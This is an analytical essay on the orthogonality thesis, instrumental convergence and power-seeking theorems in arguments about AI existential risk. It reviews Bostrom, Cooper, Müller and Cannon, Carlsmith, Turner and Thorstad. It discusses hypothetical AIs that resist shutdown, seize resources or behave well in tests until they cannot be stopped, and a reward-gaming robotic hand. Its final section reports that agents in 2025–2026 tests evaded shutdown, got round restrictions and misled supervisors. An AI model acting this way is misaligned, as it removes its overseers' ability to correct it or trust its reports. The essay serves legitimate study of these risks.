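Many people expect a very intelligent machine to also be wise and kind. Bostrom blames the habit of reading human motives into things that don't have them. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress, apparently because the artist assumed that an insect would find her attractive.

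An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, to calculate digits of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A machine with the last of these goals, called a paperclip maximiser, became the standard example in the debate.

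Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves open whether the ends are any good. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being who understood them, a machine could plan superbly yet lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long.

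Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, found the view he opposed surprisingly common. Kornai, for example, took seriously an argument that any agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent or be inconsistent. Waser held that AIs starting from a few mild constraints would all tend towards particular moralities. Armstrong answered them with a question from an online commenter, who asked how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

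Bostrom concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would care about others. In a footnote, he says the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

### The weak form and the strong form

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, an intelligent agent could carry out the task of making paperclips, so some possible agent pursues that goal. In the strong form, that agent also needs no special twist or defect, and having the goal is no harder for a mind than working out how to achieve it.

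To make the strong form plausible, Arbital describes aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would easily work out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could reason the same way without being paid. The argument doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue however much the aliens paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

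The strong form is about how well a mind with a strange goal could think, though it may sound like a claim about how often engineers would produce such a mind. Arbital says plainly that the thesis doesn't cover whether researchers would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice machine.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted even this limited version of the thesis. In the comments on the entry, he called 99 per cent confidence in it far too high. He suspected that some goals might be harder for powerful systems to keep than others, and that humane goals were more likely than paperclips to be among the harder ones. If he is right, the thesis is false and the outlook is worse, so rejecting the thesis is not in itself a reason to worry less.

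### Cooper's three claims

In 2022 Sasha Cooper accused effective altruists who worry about AI of sliding between three claims, all under the name of the orthogonality thesis.

1. Possibility: a highly intelligent machine could have almost any motives, so it will not necessarily be friendly.
2. Likelihood: there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
3. Independence: intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so alignment, which means giving an AI goals that people want it to have, is extremely unlikely to succeed.

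Cooper treats the possibility claim as the motte and the other two claims as baileys, with the independence claim the harder of the two to defend. The argument from independence to disaster is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. If we can infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible goals, which will almost certainly miss that fraction.

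The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading. It means "at right angles", and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. But the axes of a graph are at right angles even when the quantities they measure are related. If a doctor plots her patients' heights against their weights, she will find that the taller ones are mostly heavier, even though short, heavy patients and tall, light ones are possible. In statistics, however, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Cooper found that the most popular answers on a statistics forum took it that way, and a reader who does the same will think that Bostrom has asserted the independence claim.

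Bostrom's own wording makes it easier to confuse what is possible with what is likely. His 2012 paper says that agents can "freely vary" along the two axes and refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals". In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor also finds his phrase "could in principle" ambiguous. Perhaps an agent can exist for every combination of intelligence and goal, but some combinations are far more natural and common than others.

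Cooper also objects to Armstrong, who argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal "can exist". For machines that people could build, Armstrong retreats to what he calls a weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that few combinations are impossible, but finds it more natural to read the phrase to mean that all goals are about equally likely. That reading is possible, but in a section that Cooper doesn't quote, Armstrong says that the training of real AIs will probably aim at a narrow range of possible goals. He adds that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. Armstrong would not have written that section if he had wanted readers to believe the independence claim. Cooper doesn't think that either Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead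 anyone.

Later writers were less careful. In a paper comparing spending on AI safety and emergency food, Denkenberger and three colleagues wrote that a machine's goals would be "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom. The citation is sound if they meant that the goals could be anything, but if they meant that all goals were equally likely, they were using an argument for the motte to support the bailey, which is Shackel's basic fallacy.

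In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, describes a scenario he associates with Bostrom, in which a single machine rapidly improves itself. He writes that the machine's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Cooper wasn't sure whether this claim was Bostrom's or MacAskill's own. Either way, it may be an overstatement, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey move, because MacAskill states it openly and Cooper doesn't show him giving it up under challenge.

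Cooper's evidence that people actually slide from "possible" to "likely" comes from conversations in which several effective altruists answered doubts about the level of risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's remark about the axes. That is a poor answer, since someone who doubts that a disaster is likely may already accept that it is possible. But Cooper doesn't name or quote these people, so readers can't check what they said next.

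Cooper tried to measure the confusion with two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Somebody then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither one logically implies the other. Cooper reworded the poll, and 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is possible. But someone commented early in the second poll that the absence of any statistical relationship was "clearly false", which probably put later voters off that answer.

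The results almost reversed, so the wording and the comment may have mattered more than what people believed beforehand. Cooper estimated that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean independence, a range so wide that the polls can't have narrowed it much. Even a large and careful survey would have shown only how people understand a term, and Cooper would have needed evidence of somebody changing claims to show a motte-and-bailey move.

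### A million possible goals

We can infer very little about likelihood from the possibility claim. For example, suppose a superintelligent machine could have any of a million goals, and people could safely live with 1,000 of them.

One laboratory picks a goal by lottery. Its chance of getting an acceptable one is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 per cent.

A second laboratory trains its machine to be helpful. In 95 per cent of cases, the training produces one of 1,000 goals close to what the developers wanted, and 800 of these are acceptable. In the other 5 per cent, something goes wrong and the machine ends up with any of the remaining 999,000 goals, of which 200 are acceptable. If the goals within each group are equally likely, the chance of an acceptable goal is

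0.95 × (800 ÷ 1,000) + 0.05 × (200 ÷ 999,000) ≈ 0.76.

All million goals are possible at both laboratories, so the possibility claim is true of both. Yet the first will almost certainly fail, and the second will succeed about three times in four. The laboratories differ only in how probable their methods make each goal, and the orthogonality thesis is not a claim about that probability.

Suppose a third laboratory rewards its machine for whatever is easiest to measure. In 95 per cent of cases the machine also gets one of 1,000 goals, but only 10 of these are acceptable. In the other 5 per cent it gets one of the remaining 999,000, of which 990 are acceptable. The chance that its goal is acceptable is just under 1 per cent. So a sceptic who answers the worried camp by saying that training favours a small set of goals also needs a reason to think that it favours acceptable ones.

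Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, once put the burden of proof on people who expect friendly AI. In a comment that Cooper quotes, he asked why anyone should expect an AI's goals to come from a tiny part of an enormous space without a specific reason to think they would. Miles was arguing openly for a strong claim, so people can answer it. One answer is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and almost all of them want a machine that people can live with. Cooper lists this as perhaps the most important reason to expect friendly AI, but takes no view on how much it improves the odds.

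Arbital acknowledges that the size of the space of possible minds can prove little. If each possible mind is described by a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 of them, and so that many chances for "some mind wants paperclips" to be true, but there are just as many chances for some mind to believe that two and two make five. Arbital also concedes that a doubter may accept that such minds are possible but think them weak or unlikely ever to occur.

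The second laboratory also shows that the likelihood claim can be true, and quite frightening, even if a critic refutes the independence claim. Its machine's goals are far from random, but the laboratory still fails 24 per cent of the time. If failure would kill everyone, few people would want it to continue.

### Belrose and the passage in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought the thesis to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, introduces a recorded discussion of the book with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. In the comments, Belrose accused Bostrom himself of a motte-and-bailey argument. She wrote that he infers, on the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8, that misaligned AI is probable from the fact that it is possible. She argued that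 he would otherwise have had little need to bring up such a weak thesis.

Another commenter agreed that people often quote the thesis as though it made misalignment likely, and that this creates a motte and bailey in practice. But the commenter thought Bostrom had argued separately for the stronger claim, and quoted the passage that seemed most relevant.

In this passage from chapter 8, Bostrom repeats that we can't assume a superintelligence would share our values. He then says that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is just as possible as a benevolent one, and "in fact technically a lot easier" to build. This suggests to him that the first superintelligence may well end up with a random or crudely simple goal of this kind unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

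The argument depends on the remark about ease, which Bostrom had defended in chapter 7. A programmer can easily write a program that counts how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but would struggle to write one that measures human flourishing or justice. Someone in a hurry to get an AI working will therefore choose a meaningless goal, because it is easier to code and easier for the machine to learn. This argument is about which goals developers will probably give their machines. It is separate from the orthogonality thesis, because it could be wrong even if the thesis were true.

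It is not a strong argument, though, and both Belrose and the commenter who defended Bostrom rejected it. Developers of today's leading systems train a model on huge amounts of human writing and then reward it for behaving in ways they like, rather than coding in a final goal and waiting for the system to become intelligent. Belrose argues that some goals are much harder to instil than others because the right training data are scarce. If so, an obsession with pi might be harder to produce than a disposition to help people. Bostrom's worry is easiest to defend in a modified form, as the fear that developers will end up like the third laboratory and reward what they can measure.

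Bostrom had also grown more confident. At the end of the 2012 paper he called the pi machine "probably technically easier" to build. By 2014 he had dropped the "probably" and added the inference about the first superintelligence. He also opens chapter 7 by calling intelligence and final goals "independent variables", though he immediately explains that he means any level of one could be combined with any version of the other. Understandably, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a formal reconstruction of the book's argument, describes the thesis as saying that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals.

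Still, the book does not meet the tests for the motte-and-bailey move it is accused of. Bostrom makes both the modest claim and the stronger one, but he argues separately for the stronger one, and nobody in the exchange cites a time when he withdrew it under challenge and later returned to it. His conclusion is also fairly cautious. He calls catastrophe a "plausible default outcome", admits that his reasoning has loose ends, and then gives other reasons for concern. For example, a machine might behave well during tests until it was too strong to stop, or satisfy the instruction "make us smile" by paralysing people's faces.

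Belrose is also wrong to think that such a weak thesis would have been pointless without the fallacy. Bostrom needed it to answer people who thought that intelligence would make a machine good. The commenter seems right to make the milder criticism that Bostrom should have explicitly warned readers not to infer likelihood from possibility, and that he is partly to blame if they did.

A critic can also make an argument seem to be missing by ending a quotation too soon. Under Cooper's post, one reader quoted four points that Yudkowsky had once made to the economist Bryan Caplan. The first was the orthogonality thesis. The second was the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few means, such as power and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. The third was that AI might become much more capable very quickly, and the fourth was his conclusion that unfriendly AI was a critical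 problem to solve. The reader objected that these points showed only that AI would not necessarily be aligned, and did not show how hard alignment would be. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the first reader had not seen, begins, "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve".

### Newer versions of the charge

Critics still accept the thesis while rejecting what they think others build on it. *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay that discusses the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the basic thesis "basically inoffensive" and traces the book's prediction of doom to interpretations of the thesis. Those interpretations can't fully explain the prediction, which is about machines built with something like present techniques. The orthogonality thesis isn't about techniques, so the prediction also needs a premise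 about what present ones produce.

*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that a machine can't work out from facts alone which final goal to have, but its author doubts that this shows much about how a machine would pursue its goal.

The most ambitious recent version is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay. It distinguishes logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, from empirical orthogonality, the claim that realistic training and competition could plausibly put one in charge. The author accepts the first claim and thinks people use the paperclip maximiser fairly when they want to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. But the author thinks they also use it to imply, without argument, that a machine could rethink everything it knows and still keep such a dull goal.

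According to the essay, keeping the goal of making paperclips would take a machine a lot of effort. It would have to preserve the idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely, keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, it would be competing with machines that valued intelligence for its own sake and didn't need to make this effort. The author expects those machines to win, though not necessarily to be kind to people. The author also admits that a machine with a stupid goal might take control before the others could outcompete it, and regards this possibility as the crux.

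This argument is worth having as a claim about likelihood, and it would count against anyone who treats paperclips as the expected result, but it is weaker as an accusation. One commenter asked who holds the view under attack, since Arbital's strong form is about designing a mind from scratch. The commenter agreed that competition favours some goals over others, but said nobody had denied it. Another noticed that the author was inconsistent about the target. The essay opposes the view that a machine "should be expected" to keep a thin goal, but a note added at the top describes the opposing view as being that a machine "can" do so, which blurs the distinction between the likely and the possible that the essay was meant to enforce.

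A reader who sympathised with the essay said that the slide from possible to likely happens in discussion. Somebody suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal, and others reply, "but orthogonality thesis!" The reader couldn't easily give a specific example when asked, and someone sensibly suggested listening for examples and remembering them. Somebody also posted the result of Cooper's first poll in the thread, 14 out of 16, but not the result of the second.

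## Whether "intelligence" and "power-seeking" keep one meaning

Some philosophers also think that an important word changes its meaning partway through the worried camp's reasoning. The same thing happens to "bats" in the argument that bats are mammals and some bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. If they are right, the reasoning can fail even though each premise is true in the sense its author intended. One version of the complaint is about "intelligence", and another is about what it means for a machine to seek power.

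### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for worry to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that people have, only more so. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to goals that one already has. Bostrom adopts roughly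 this meaning when he states the orthogonality thesis. With the two senses marked, the premises become:

1. People may well build AI with superhuman *general* intelligence, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.

So nothing follows about the goals of the machine in the first premise. To repair the argument, its defenders have to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon think either sense makes a premise false.

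Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both places. People can reflect on their goals and change them. A man brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this wasn't worth doing and stop. A machine that outperformed people at virtually everything should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon doubt that it could have just any goal.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both places. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. In the stories told by people worried about AI, a chess machine becomes dangerous when it considers that wider world and realises that it would win more games with more electricity, or with no people to switch it off.

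Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a machine that can widen its view in this way already has general intelligence, and they see no reason why it wouldn't also examine its own goal.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary machine that plays Go. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if it is turned off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they apparently never expect it to conclude that killing everyone is bad, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first set of conclusions but not the second.

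### Understanding morality without caring about it

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have all of these thoughts. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would reject the claim because it is false. It could also consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering", the machine would accept the claim but would still need a reason to care.

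The machine would also have little reason to change its goal. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine converts to preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then convert because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

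The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine with paperclips as its final goal couldn't look beyond that goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

According to Häggström, the worry would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

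Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that the third condition gives less protection than it seems to. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers without being motivated to act on them. Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung points out that this is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. When a psychopath can explain why cruelty is wrong, internalists say that he isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong. They would have to say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but its insincerity would not make it less dangerous.

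Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding them for certain results. Engineers can use it to make systems excel at many things, including pointless ones, such as going round in circles in a video game to collect points. This suggests that skill and goals can vary independently in machines. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks whatever it is rewarded for. A system might be able to learn to play a video game for a silly reward but be unable to learn to run a company that way.

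People do revise their goals, which seems to support Müller and Cannon. Dung suggests that a person's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't convincing, since hunger strikers override their need for food for a cause. Historical evidence is more helpful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point to vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without ever reconsidering their aims. Those people had general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, so being able to reflect on a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up.

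### One sense for both premises

Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any kind of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal or other. That makes the dispute sound like one about how to classify abilities. Bales and colleagues avoid it by suggesting the word "supercapability", which means being extremely good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. The argument can then do without the word "intelligence":

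1. People may well build AI that is far better than they are at planning, persuasion, research and other tasks that bring power, and they might lose control of it.
2. AI that is far better than people at those tasks could have almost any final goal.
3. So people might lose control of AI whose goals conflict with their survival.

Both premises are now about the same machines. These machines can consider the wider picture, as the general does, so a critic can't dismiss them as Go programs. Müller and Cannon could still reject the second premise by arguing that such a machine would reflect on a bad goal and drop it. But that would be a disagreement about how machines behave, and Häggström and Dung have given reasons for the opposite view. By Stoneham's standard, an argument doesn't equivocate if its author has reasons for both premises under one meaning. The accusation of equivocation therefore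 fails, although Müller and Cannon were right that Bostrom explains "intelligence" in two ways.

The repaired argument concludes only that something might happen, as Häggström acknowledges. He writes that a risk is any probability above zero, so the argument can hold despite considerable doubt about its premises. He adds that he doesn't think the probability is tiny. He puts it at around 10 per cent over the next hundred years and refers readers to a separate book for his reasons. Unlike the man at the public meeting, he doesn't treat agreement that the probability is above zero as agreement that it is more than tiny.

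### From useful to catastrophic

The complaint about power-seeking begins with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few means serve a wide range of final goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, the robot has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Bostrom's list of such means includes surviving, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

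In Bostrom's definition, attaining certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for many goals and many situations. The definition goes on to say that this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two statements and adds a third, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

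1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it to some degree, since he wants to be paid every month. That doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people would rob a bank than accept a salary, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Each of Thorstad's claims can be true while the next, stronger one is false.

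The example works well against anyone who thinks that Goal Realization alone proves Goal Pursuit. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his values, and people who worry about AI risk are concerned about machines that lack such values. Someone who cared only about money might well rob the bank if he were sure of getting away with it. The dispute therefore depends on how far from decent a machine's values are likely to be, and we can't learn that from the usefulness of money.

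Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions even the step from a goal to a reason for acting. If an umbrella is full of holes, putting it up won't help you stay dry, so you have no reason to do it. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that this claim is false on both of two leading accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal. At the least, having enormous resources is clearly different from trying to get them. Almost anyone could use a billion pounds, but trying to steal it might leave them worse off.

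### Carlsmith's six premises

The worried camp can best answer Thorstad by pointing to an argument that has a separate premise for each stage. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets one out in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is about systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would do for those plans. In slightly simplified form, the premises are that by 2070:

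1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
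5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates how likely each of his six premises is if the earlier ones are true. Someone can find every premise fairly plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each premise had a probability of 60 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be 0.6⁶, or just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate in April 2021 was about 5 per cent, though he gave different premises different probabilities. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

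Carlsmith supports his third and fourth premises partly with Goal Realization. If power helps achieve most goals, it will be hard to find useful goals that give a system no reason to seek power. Goal Pursuit is close to the fourth premise. Thorstad thinks the fifth and sixth premises need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they don't require a claim that strong. The fourth premise is about some of the systems in use, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. The fifth adds up the effects of many systems, so humanity could lose power without any one of them trying to take all of it. If a thousand systems each took control of one company or power station and refused to give it back, people might lose control of the economy even though none of the systems aimed to rule the world.

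Carlsmith also limits what he means by "seeking power". In one example, a system that runs an electricity grid has a faulty goal, and during certain storms it supplies only one of the two towns it should. This misalignment could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain power over anyone. Carlsmith then distinguishes a system that would seek power in some physically possible situation from one that will do so in the situations it actually meets. Someone could easily show that a system is dangerous in the first sense and then argue as if they had shown the second. Carlsmith's premises concern the situations that systems would meet in use.

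Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes how it could turn out to be false. Training might produce systems that pursue faulty goals but never consider plans for gaining power. He thinks this would be difficult, since such a system would have to keep ignoring something it was able to notice. Even so, he lists this part of his case among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and warns that people may confuse weaker and stronger concepts at different points in their reasoning. He uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites anyone who objects to the word to use the list instead. Carlsmith's argument still holds after this substitution, which is the one Shackel used against Foucault.

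None of this proves the premises. To support the third, Carlsmith argues that developers often have to reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, people rewarded a robotic hand when it appeared to be grasping an object, and it learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. He also considers what might prevent the later premises from coming true. For instance, governments might ban certain systems after a few damaging failures, as they have restricted other dangerous technologies.

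Thorstad objects that such failures are too small to support the conclusion. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, because nobody wanted it to have that preference, but it wouldn't destroy humanity as a result. To reach catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about human beings losing power, or care so much about something else that it accepted this loss. "Misaligned" can therefore cause the same trouble as "power-seeking" if an argument establishes slight misalignment and then relies on extreme misalignment. Carlsmith doesn't hide the difference, since his fourth and fifth premises are about large-scale harm, but it is fair to ask whether his evidence is strong enough to establish the extreme kind.

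### What the power-seeking theorem counts

Some researchers have tried to support the claims about power with mathematics. The best-known result is from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a major AI conference in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

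Suppose a machine comes to a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it can then enter a library, a garden or a workshop and stay there for good. Only the reward in the final state matters in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, one to each. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to go right and avoid shutdown.

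The proof relies on swaps. In any of the six cases where shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the library's gives the library the highest reward, so the machine should go right. Turner and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, you can do this whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. However you first assign the rewards, at least as many rearrangements make the side with more options the better choice as make the other side better.

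They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, the formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much future rewards count. The average is over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, a machine that has shut down can get only the reward for shutdown, which averages 2.5 over the 24 cases. A machine at the junction can pick the best of three states. That gives it a reward of 4 in three-quarters of the cases and 3 in the rest, an average of 3.75. By this definition, it has more power at the junction.

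This is a reasonable definition, but it makes "power" much milder than the word sounds in a headline. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that for most reward functions the robot should avoid immediately breaking the vase, since breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Sparing the vase therefore counts as seeking power by their definition, though not in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations.

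The theorem supports a version of Goal Realization, since keeping options open helps an agent under most arrangements of rewards. To get to Goal Pursuit, you have to assume that the machine's goals are like a random draw from those arrangements. As the example of the laboratories showed, training can make a goal far more or far less likely than a random draw would. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

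The theorem doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they present this as going beyond what they have proved, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

The original paper treats the reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. In a footnote to a later version, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, Turner also warned that this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded for winning, and false in others. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may come to like sitting, or biscuits, or its owner. Turner now thinks it was a mistake to rely on optimal policies as a guide to real agents.

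In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extend the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that people can redirect them towards different goals by changing a setting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also describes work by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that if an agent could have learned any of several goals that fit its training, it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results make the theorem more relevant to real machines, but they concern keeping options open and staying switched on, which is far less than disempowering humanity.

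### Thorstad's objections to the counting

Thorstad objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large collection of states that the machine can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If the fork leads to ten Dreamland states on the left and still to three states on the right, the highest reward will be on the left in 10 cases out of 13. By the theorem's reasoning, most machines would now choose to count sheep.

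Anyone who accepts this result has an easy way to make machines harmless, and so has much less to fear from machines that avoid shutdown. Others will find it absurd, because a sensible machine would see little difference between one sheep and another and would treat Dreamland much like shutdown. They are surely right, but then we can't predict what a machine will do from the number of states on each side of the fork unless those states differ in ways that matter to its goals. A defender of the theorem could reply that money and survival, unlike sheep, do lead to outcomes that differ in this way. That is plausible, but it is an extra claim about the machine's goals that isn't part of the theorem.

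Thorstad makes a similar point about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he much prefers to help. If you list every order of preference among the four acts, a crime comes first in 18 of the 24, as in the fork example. But his upbringing made some orders much more likely than others, so he didn't avoid being a criminal by luck. He also wouldn't become more dangerous if someone thought of ten more crimes. Similarly, how likely a machine is to avoid shutdown depends on how people trained it. This is a good reason not to treat the 24 orders as equally likely, but it's no reason to think the training will go as well as Thorstad's upbringing did.

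### What a chatbot says and what agents do

Thorstad thinks training will go fairly well, partly because modern language models understand morality. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone alive tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad described the same task to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone to speed up its research. It replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad concedes that this was far from the best model available. He had made a similar case in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which may explain why a paper from June 2026 relies on such an old model.

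The model's age matters less than the kind of evidence it provides. The answer shows that GPT-4o could tell which response was morally acceptable, which is good evidence against old stories of machines too literal-minded to understand an instruction. But Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation applies here too. A company that wanted to know whether an accountant would steal would learn little by asking him whether stealing was wrong, and more by looking at what he did when he had access to the accounts.

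By 2025 and 2026, researchers could observe AI agents that used tools and carried out long tasks on their own. In some tests, agents interfered with attempts to shut them down, got round restrictions or misled their human supervisors. Some of these agents ran on models that could explain why such behaviour was wrong. The findings weaken Thorstad's inference that a model that gives a good answer will also behave well.

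They also give some support to Goal Pursuit, because they show that real systems sometimes preserve their options or extend their control when nobody wants them to. The support is limited because researchers often designed the tests so that misbehaviour was the easiest way to finish the task, and many agents behaved well in them. An agent that disables a shutdown command may be seeking power in the way Bostrom described, or it may just be too rigid in following an instruction to finish its work. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

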